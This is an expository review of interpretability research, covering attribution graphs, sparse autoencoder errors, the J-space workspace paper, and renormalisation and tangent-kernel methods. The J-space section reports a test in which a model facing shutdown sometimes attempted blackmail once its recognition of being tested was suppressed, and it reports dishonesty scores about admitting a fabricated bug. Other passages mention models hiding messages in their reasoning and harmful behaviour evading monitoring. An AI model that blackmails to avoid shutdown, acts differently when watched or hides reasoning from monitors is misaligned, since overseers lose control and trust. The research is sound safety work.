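Ameisen and colleagues measure the error's importance in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the input to influential nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt. One of their example graphs, from the 18-layer model, had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. One would expect such a gap from errors that compound at each step. If 80% of the input is accounted for at every step, 64% remains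 traceable after two steps and 51% after three.

Shorter paths therefore help, which is a large part of the case for cross-layer features. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. But the network may not use these shorter paths. In a prompt about Copenhagen, the single-layer version showed a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. If the network does compute the answer through such a chain, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the computation.

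Pruning a graph also increases the share of influence that comes from the unexplained part. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, but the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with transcoders for Google's Gemma models. On some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active features left the output unchanged, which the paper attributes at least partly to information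 in the error term.

Freezing the errors also hides how they would respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the effects became badly wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they were better at reconstructing activations. The graphs are still useful for finding which features matter, since one feature's estimated influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. But they hold as a closed description under intervention only over a few layers.

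The method has other gaps that error nodes don't show. Attention patterns are fixed inputs, so a graph can show what information moved between words but not why. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally" but misses the important step, in which attention selects the word that followed "Aunt" last time. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. In Haiku, for example, familiar names switch off "can't answer" features.

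Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Features that no name quite fits

Many features are also more specific than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Supernodes address this by merging the features that matter for a given prompt, but another prompt may need a different grouping.

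Addition allowed a more exact check, because researchers could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Haiku has features for pairs of final digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these activate features for sums ending in 5. From text examples alone, the researchers had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the second fits 32 + 53. Mistakes like this are harder to catch for a feature that concerns refusals, because nobody can list every relevant input.

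### The unexplained remainder

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" to mean the variation in activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to explain. If it consisted only of rare features, larger autoencoders would eventually find them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tested this prediction on autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

They used a linear map to predict the error vector, x − x̂, from the activations x. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. As autoencoders grew, the linear error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features also stayed roughly constant.

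The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ in kind. New autoencoders trained on each part left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear map should be able to predict its squared length from x. This prediction was less accurate for the nonlinear error, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features. The nonlinear error still affects the model's output, since adding either part back improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

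A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Features from earlier components predicted only 4–14% of that part. Engels and colleagues conclude that scaling may not be the only or best way to make progress. Their evidence for an error floor comes from extrapolating a flat trend in a few layers. It applies to sparse sums of directions, so another form of description might avoid the floor.

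Features whose values form a curve or surface, called feature manifolds, are one possible reason to use variables of another form. In modular addition, for example, numbers lie on a circle, and the natural variable is an angle. An autoencoder has no angle variables, so it covers the circle with many features that each respond to one arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on points on a circle could keep lowering their loss by adding more features that respond to narrower arcs.

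Manifolds might use up capacity that an autoencoder needs for rarer features. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n units reduce the loss on a manifold to n^−β. Assigning a unit to the i-th feature then lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to i^−(1+α), while adding an n-th unit to the manifold lowers it by an amount proportional to n^−(1+β). If β is smaller than α, the gains from the manifold fall more slowly, so training keeps adding units to it. The number of distinct features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of units in the autoencoder. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an autoencoder ten times larger finds about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation with a single common manifold, 100 million units found only 3 million distinct features.

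Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features in a language model. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped subdividing early. If real features look like that, the problem may not arise. But even a mild version of the problem would affect the names given to features, since two dozen arcs are a much worse description than one angle.

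### Rewriting a layer in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025) at the research group EleutherAI tested nameability directly in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They replaced a transcoder's feature values with values that another model predicted from written explanations, then measured how well the rewritten model still worked.

One study trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. On each token, 32 features were active. For every feature, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a one-sentence explanation. Given this explanation and a new passage, a second model, Llama 3 8B, rated how strongly the last token should activate the feature. Doing this for every feature on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

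Llama predicted high values far too often, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled its predictions to match each feature's real distribution of values, including how often the feature is zero. They kept the 32 largest predictions for each token, passed them through the transcoder's original decoder and put the result back into Pythia. For each resulting loss, the table shows how much of the training data an earlier version of Pythia with the same loss had seen.

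| Sixth MLP layer | Equivalent share of training data |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real feature values | about 25% |
| Transcoder with values predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | about the same as with predicted values |
| Transcoder with predicted values, not rescaled | almost none |

The explanations were thus about as useful as deleting the layer's output. When Paulo and Belrose replaced just the best-explained features, the loss was only slightly lower than when they set those features to zero, and for randomly chosen features it was higher. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

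The main reason was false alarms. Using the explanations, Llama correctly identified inactive features about 80% of the time on average. Each token has 32,736 inactive features and only 32 active ones, so this error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms per token. Even 99% accuracy would produce more than 300. The rescaling removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions. Common tests of explanations can hide this problem. The test that Paulo and Belrose used to rank features had 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was inactive, whereas a typical feature is inactive 99.9% of the time in ordinary text.

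The experiment tests closure and nameability together, but the first row of the table helps to separate them. With the real feature values, the loss is due to what the transcoder leaves out, and it is already large for a single layer. The further loss comes from using the names, though part of it may be due to Llama's errors and part to the rescaling, which Paulo and Belrose based on a fairly small sample. When they rescaled with the true distribution for the test passages, the rewritten model did better than one with the output set to zero, but this rescaling used information that the explanations don't contain.

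The test was also harder than closure requires, because Llama had to predict each feature from the text, while a closed description could predict it from named variables in earlier layers. Short rules between layers might work where one-sentence definitions fail. Paulo and Belrose suggest making explanations more specific by contrasting features that are easy to confuse. Their result applies to one layer of a small model, but rewriting every layer would be harder, and they expected that doing so would make even this model unusable.

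### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Simple linear probes worked better and needed little compute, and in 2025 the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple baselines could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, though they didn't rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere.

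These results are weaker evidence about closure than they might seem. A probe is trained on labelled examples of one concept, while an autoencoder divides up the activations without any information about which concepts will be tested. A set of features could determine the next layer's features well and still be worse than a probe at picking out harmful requests. But if the concept people care about is not among the features, or is spread across many of them, the description is less useful even if it is closed.

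Researchers disagree about what to do next and have split into an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one. Ambitious researchers still want to break a network down into variables and the programs that operate on them. This camp includes OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers and the hope of completely rewriting a network in those terms. Pragmatic researchers ask whether a method beats simpler ones at a useful task, even if most of the network remains unexplained. Only the ambitious camp needs anything like a closed description. A pragmatist can use an attribution graph without understanding it. For example, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* looks for structural signs in the graph that a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong.

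Work from 2026 has given both camps some support. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Researchers can't run this check on a language model because nobody knows its true features. Artificial data may imitate real activations poorly, but a method that misses most of the known features gives little reason to trust the features it lists for a language model.

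Circuit tracing has spread to more models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text, although people still have to work out the final circuit from the graph. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the local replacement model much as it was in 2025, with fixed attention patterns and a correction for each layer, so the error nodes remain. *ADAG* tries to automate the naming. It groups units by what influences them and what they influence, and a language model then describes each group. To pass a test much like the one in the rewriting experiment, the descriptions must let a simulator predict the group's measured effects.

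## Representations a language model can put into words

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders find a feature first and then look for a name that fits it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic start from the names instead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they find, for each token in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that token. They use these directions to define a part of the activations called the J-space.

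The title refers to global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which many specialized processes run in parallel without our awareness. In this account, we become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processes can read. The paper examines whether language models contain something that does the same job and takes no position on whether they have experiences. A workspace would be a good place to look for a closed description, because it would hold a few widely used variables that already have names.

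### From words to directions

If someone slightly changes the residual stream at one token in a middle layer, the final layer changes too, both at that token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this effect. But the Jacobian for a single prompt includes connections that hold only in that prompt. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British person talking about the Napoleonic Wars, for whom "enemy" makes "France" more likely, although the two ideas have no general connection. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts:

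J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t).

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and the average covers all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives one direction per token. The further an activation extends along the direction for "spider", the more it disposes the model to output "spider", either at the current position or a later one. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

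A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of all the tokens' directions could reproduce any activation. The J-space contains only combinations of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. Each of the model's activations is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

The Jacobian lens applies one fixed matrix per layer, so it can't carry out the rest of the network's computation. This makes its variables more useful than one that copies the network's final answer, although they too are defined by the model's later output. Researchers train an older method, the tuned lens, to predict the model's output from each layer, so it does tend to copy the final answer. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars",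 then "red". The tuned lens is better at predicting the next token, but on two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's direction.

### Signs of a workspace

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet, the J-space has recognizable content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lens mostly shows noise, and in later layers it mostly shows the next token. Within that range, about 25 directions are typically active at once, but they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

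The rest of the network uses this small part heavily. MLP layers amplify the lens's directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads seem to specialize in copying J-space content from one token to another. Switching off the top 1% of these heads changed the J-space substantially. In the worst-affected layers, only 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words stayed in the top 25, versus 86% when the researchers switched off random heads. But the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, versus 2% for random heads.

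Two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory commented on drafts of the paper, and two of their objections led to new analyses (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). One objection was that 25 concepts seemed too many, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The 25 active words may therefore express only a few ideas.

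The other objection was that the paper hadn't shown information entering the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory requires. The researchers responded by blending the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they jumped to one country or the other. Such jumps could keep small errors from growing, much as in a digital circuit. Activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, but later and less sharply.

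### Swapping a word the model never says

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in Sonnet's J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, while leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6.

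On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of the answer "8", because then both swaps should work at the same depth.

These swaps don't show whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. The researchers therefore built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply China and subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of such a representation explained only 10–15% of its variance. They then swapped the J-space part and the remainder separately on 90 questions.

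| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

So the small part that has names does most of the work on these questions.

The method works less well for some kinds of concept. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, in prompts about different facts, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, and 101 did when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Sonnet may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not line up with the directions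 for number words.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The same information can pass through the J-space in one task and bypass it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" was in the J-space during all of these tasks, even the ones that didn't depend on it.

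In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were roughly equal in length. It broke its lines in about the right places, although no character count appeared in the J-space. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46. The count now appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

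The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. This barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version of the removal, and performance on translation, summarizing and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku model. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little, but about 25 directions are usually active, so the tasks that were barely affected may still have used the remaining ones.

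Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that need the J-space as flexible and the others as automatic. Answering trivia questions without answer choices needed the J-space, for instance, but answering multiple-choice knowledge questions did not. The researchers say they can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space. Finding the range of inputs over which a claim of closure holds would therefore require testing each task.

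### Closed for part of the way

The swaps in the table give evidence both for and against closure from one layer to the next. Changing the remainder while holding the J-space values fixed produced the predicted answer only 6% of the time, so the remainder has little separate influence on these answers. But when the J-space values were free to change, the same swap produced the predicted answer 28% of the time. Most of that effect must have come from the remainder changing later J-space values, which is closure error.

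The character counts are a simpler example. Before the count appears, the J-space may contain the same words for a line of 46 characters as for a line of 52. If the model needs the count, different numbers then appear there for the two lines. The information that distinguishes the two lines must come from outside the J-space. So must all of the J-space's initial content, since the lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what determines which information enters.

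Dehaene and Naccache point to a related difference from the brain, where feedback between regions sustains the contents of the workspace. The J-space has little such self-sustaining activity. Gurnee and colleagues note that a transformer can instead use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. However, the weights that determine which tokens attention retrieves from align less closely with the J-space than the weights that carry the content do, so part of the rule for updating the J-space probably depends on variables without names.

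The researchers came closest to writing down such a rule when they drew an attribution graph for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Its nodes are J-space words, with extra nodes for the remainder at each layer and token. Most of the influence on the output passes through these extra nodes, but swaps showed that the named ones matter at some steps:

| Step | What the J-space contains | Effect of swaps |
|---|---|---|
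| 4 + 17 = 21 | the result, but little sign of the addition | swapping 4 or 17 does almost nothing |
| 21 × 2 = 42 | 21, "doubled" and 42 | swapping "doubled" for "tripled" gives 70 |
| 42 + 7 = 49 | 42 and 49, but 7 only in part | swapping 7 has a partial effect |

The answer 70 equals 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 more likely, so later steps use each value as expected. The multiplication appears to have a small closed description, in which "21" and "doubled" determine "42". The additions before and after it depend on quantities that the J-space names only partly or not at all.

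This suggests a weaker form of closure, in which the nameable variables may follow short rules among themselves for a few steps, inside a larger system that has no closed description in nameable variables. A precise version of this claim would have to list what enters from outside the set and at which layers. Counting everything else as outside input would make the claim empty, because any set of variables is closed by that standard.

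The swaps show what the network does with a variable, but not whether the J-space would carry it forward by itself, because the researchers usually imposed the new value across a range of layers. A direct test would change the J-space at one layer, predict its contents at the next layer from the named values alone, and measure the error.

The named variables may not capture everything the J-space contains. The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". An extended version recovers whole words, and the researchers used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But a list of active words doesn't show how they are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that a dog bit a man or that a man bit a dog, so the list can't be used to predict what the model will say about who was hurt. The researchers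 also can't interpret some readouts.

### What the named part can reveal

A partly closed description can still help explain a model's behaviour. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the removal.

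The researchers also predicted that changing what a model would say about a situation if asked would change how it acts there when not asked. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it during a task, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit to having made up a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, which measured deception in role-play, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it to 0.23. The directions therefore accounted for most of the improvement on the first test and just over half on the second.

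These results don't show that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch harmful behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic, so that it bypasses the J-space as line breaking does.

Anthropic has released code for the method, so other researchers can check it on models whose weights are public. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on one such model for the collection of outside commentaries. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a community article from July 2026, also reproduces a small example on an open model. Someone could use the same tools to run the layer-to-layer test of closure.

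## Searching for coarse variables first

Researchers can look first for a few combinations of many units that matter at a chosen scale, and explain the individual units later, if at all. The overlaps in the student and teacher networks are coarse variables of this kind, but an ordinary network has no teacher, so researchers have to find the combinations another way. Physicists often use renormalisation for this, a family of methods for working out which quantities still matter when a system is described at larger scales.

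### Removing every second spin

The Ising chain, a simple model of a magnet, shows how renormalisation works. It is a long row of spins, each +1 or −1. Every pair of neighbours contributes a factor to the probability of an arrangement, e^K if the two spins agree and e^(−K) if they differ, so neighbours agree more often when K is larger.

Suppose we only want to describe every second spin. Take three spins in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the contributions from the two possible values of the middle one:

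e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)).

This is 2 cosh 2K when the outer spins agree and 2 when they differ. A direct link of strength K′ between the outer spins would favour agreement by a factor of e^(2K′), so it has the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. Rearranging gives

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with weaker links. We can treat their spacing as the new unit of distance, which is the rescaling step, and then remove every second spin again. If there is also a weak magnetic field h that favours +1, each round multiplies it by about 1 + tanh 2K. Starting from K = 1 and h = 0.001, we get:

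| Spacing in the original chain | Link K | Field h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.0037 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.0059 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.0072 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated steps and irrelevant if it shrinks. Here the field is relevant and the link is irrelevant, so someone who looks only at every sixteenth spin can almost ignore the link but has to know the field. The pair K and h is closed under the procedure because their current values determine their next ones.

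On a square grid, removing every second spin works less well. Each removed spin has four neighbours, and summing over it links all four, including the diagonal pairs. Each further round adds links over longer distances. Keeping only some of these links makes the description inexact, as happened with the overlaps for inputs that have a preferred direction. Whether a coarse description stays small therefore depends on which details one averages out.

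### What scale-aware interpretability would add

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Lauren Greenspan and eleven colleagues, several of them physicists, propose adapting these methods to trained networks. They hope the framework can give researchers a principled way to choose a level of detail and to limit the effect of whatever they leave out. They don't claim that networks are strictly renormalisable.

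Sparse autoencoders show why this is needed. In a larger autoencoder, a feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The method doesn't show which of these levels the network uses, and two autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't limit how much the unreconstructed part can affect the network. Greenspan and colleagues worry about detail that looks like noise at one level but matters at another, such as a message a model hides in apparently random words of its written reasoning.

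They want to build a toy model and a general tool. The toy model would be a small network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, so researchers could check whether it discards detail as a theory predicts. The tool would be used on real models, as sparse autoencoders are now. A user would supply a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, a quantity to preserve, such as task performance, and a permitted error. The tool would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that quantity, and a bound on the effect of everything else.

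The bound would guarantee that, with the coarse variables fixed, changes confined to the discarded directions move the chosen quantity by at most ε. It would therefore limit the largest closure error, which interventions can't do. If the effects of discarded details shrink at every step, as K does in the Ising chain, the bound might also avoid the compounding errors that weakened short proofs about small networks.

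However, Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound, which could allow rare exceptions, is a more reasonable goal than a strict one. They also warn of what physicists call dangerously irrelevant quantities, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

The paper is a plan and a review of earlier work, and it contains no such bound for a trained language model. The nearest results concern idealised networks. In one study it reviews, physicists renormalised a theory of very wide networks in which learning amounts to fitting fixed patterns of different strengths. Averaging out the weakest patterns, which are impossible to learn from the available data, leaves a simpler theory of the learnable ones, with an adjusted noise level. This theory can predict how the error falls with more data on many real datasets. But the patterns are fixed in advance, so the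 result doesn't show how to find the features that an ordinary network learns.

### What counts as near

Renormalisation needs a notion of distance to determine what counts as fine detail and which parts to average together. A network has no obvious equivalent. The neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural order, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change what the network computes, so picking out every second neuron would be arbitrary.

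One answer is to take the scale from the data. In a text, grammar depends largely on nearby words, while the topic and the speaker stay the same over long stretches. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have a clearer scale, because adding noise destroys fine texture first and overall composition last. When researchers added more than a critical amount of noise to an image and had the model remove it, the restored image almost never showed the original kind of object.

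Another answer is to define distance through information. Researchers pick a small region of a system, skip a buffer zone around it, and look for a few variables in the region that carry as much information as possible about everything beyond the buffer. A wider buffer filters out more short-range detail, so its width sets the scale. This method has found coarse variables in physical systems without being given them in advance, and newer versions can use distances along a graph. A neural network's connections also form a graph, but in a dense layer every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so counting connections hardly separates near from far.

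Greenspan and colleagues expect that any natural scale for networks will combine several such measures, and that finding it will take experiments. It is somewhat reassuring that in physics many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. But a scheme that averages only over neighbours in one set of variables can mix distant parts in another set, so one valid scheme may give much more readable results than another.

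A failed search will also be hard to learn from. If discarding fine detail damages a network's performance, the researchers may have chosen the wrong scale, cutoff or measure of relevance, or the network may have no separation of scales.

### Grouping the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel defines nearness by how the network itself responds to training. For two inputs x and x′, it measures how strongly a small training step on one changes the output for the other:

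K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the weights θ. For a network with two weights and the output f(x) = awx, this gives (a² + w²)xx′. The factor a² + w² is the same variable that closed the two-weight description of training.

Each eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so it can serve as a candidate feature, ranked by its eigenvalue. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the top eigenvectors match features that researchers already know. One test used a network without attention that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. The kernel's largest eigenvalues came in two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. The first block matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The second block scored 26.5 out of 28 for the waves in a + b,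 while random directions scored 1.8.

The untrained network already had the first block, which follows from how the network receives its inputs, so this block is not evidence of learning. The match between the second block and the waves in a + b was weak at first and grew fastest around the start of grokking.

Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from simple stories. The features were grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it is a noun or a past-tense verb. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it. Lin compared the eigenvectors with principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The best eigenvector beat the best component on 13 of 14 properties, though often by a small margin. The scores were 0.99 and 0.96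 for nouns, and 0.80 and 0.72 for plurals.

These results are correlations, and Lin didn't test whether changing an eigenvector's feature changes what the model does. The kernel measures the sensitivity of the output, and all the properties describe the word the model is about to output. This may give the kernel an advantage it wouldn't have for intermediate steps, such as identifying the state that contains Dallas.

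The blog post *Fruit of Preterition*, which is marked "Written with Claude", proposes grouping inputs or weights into large-scale states. The method turns the kernel into a random walk that is more likely to step between strongly linked items, and groups that the walker rarely leaves become the states. A gap in the walk's eigenvalues shows how many groups there are. For example, suppose four inputs form two pairs, and at each step the walker stays in its current pair with probability 0.98 and is equally likely to land on either input in a pair. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.96, 0 and 0, and the gap after the second one indicates two groups. If the probability were 0.6, the second eigenvalue would be 0.2, and there would be no clear division.

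According to the proposal, the links between weights may look so tangled because a weight can belong to different circuits on different inputs, and averaging over all inputs mixes those circuits together. This can be tested by grouping the inputs first and recalculating the links within each group, which should give clearer divisions if the explanation is right.

The post reports no experiments, and even a clear gap would not establish closure. The walk moves from one input to another, which a network does not do, so it shows which items are similar but doesn't directly show what the network computes next. The post distinguishes this kind of grouping from grouping states by what they predict about the future. The second kind is much closer to closure, but it needs a different algorithm because prediction runs in only one direction.

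### A cortical neuron in three features

These methods don't ensure that the groups will have names. A study of neurons in the brain avoided this problem by searching only among quantities that already had names.

In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict when a type of neuron fires in the part of a rat's brain that processes touch from the whiskers. They started from detailed simulations, in which thousands of parameters describe each neuron's branches, called dendrites, and the ion channels in them. They placed the neuron in a model of the surrounding network and simulated its response to the movement of a single whisker.

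They grouped the neuron's incoming signals by arrival time (in 1-millisecond steps), distance from the cell body (in 50-micrometre steps), and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. They then optimised the weight of each group to best predict firing. Signals near the cell body had the most influence, and those more than about 500 micrometres away had almost none. Excitatory signals had the most influence about 4 milliseconds after they arrived, and inhibitory ones after about 9 milliseconds. The weighted sum predicted firing with an AUROC of 0.949.

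Most of the remaining mistakes came just after the neuron had fired, when it is harder to trigger again. Subtracting a penalty that depends on the time since the last firing raised the AUROC to 0.990. The final model uses three features: where the signals arrive, when they arrive, and how recently the neuron fired. It correctly predicted whether the neuron would fire within 25 milliseconds of the touch in 96.7% of trials.

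That figure of about 97% is for the neuron model used to develop the method. Across seven models with different shapes and ion channels, the average was 90.9% and the lowest was 85.0%. The three features predict the detailed simulation, not recordings from living neurons, although the simulation reproduces many properties of such recordings.

The reduced model is close to a closed description. If we count the incoming signals as outside input, its only internal variable is the time since the last firing, which returns to zero when the neuron fires and otherwise keeps increasing. Knowing what type of cell sent a signal didn't improve the predictions. But counting all signals within 500 micrometres equally lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.955, so the exact distances mattered.

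The conditions matter because the optimisation fits the weights to one kind of stimulus. During passive touch, signals to the far ends of the dendrites hardly affect firing, so the description can omit them. When those signals do affect firing, the same weights would miss an important influence. Bast and colleagues claim only that the three features are enough for a passive touch to a single whisker. The description holds up well for that stimulus, since all seven models needed similar weights despite their different anatomy.

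The researchers used optimisation to find the weights, but they chose the quantities themselves from ones biologists had already named, such as distance from a cell body. That quantity doesn't exist for a language model's neurons. Researchers could list other named candidates, such as grammatical properties or words in the J-space, but the search would then miss any variable that isn't on the list.

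### When two observers must share a variable

Without such a list, a search may turn up variables that match no human concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee that one observer's variables can be translated into another's.

Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden variable a natural latent of two parts of the world if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so once we know its value, one part gives no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that we can work out its value from either part alone. For two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once we know the temperature, learning about the molecules in one region gives us almost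 no information about those in the other.

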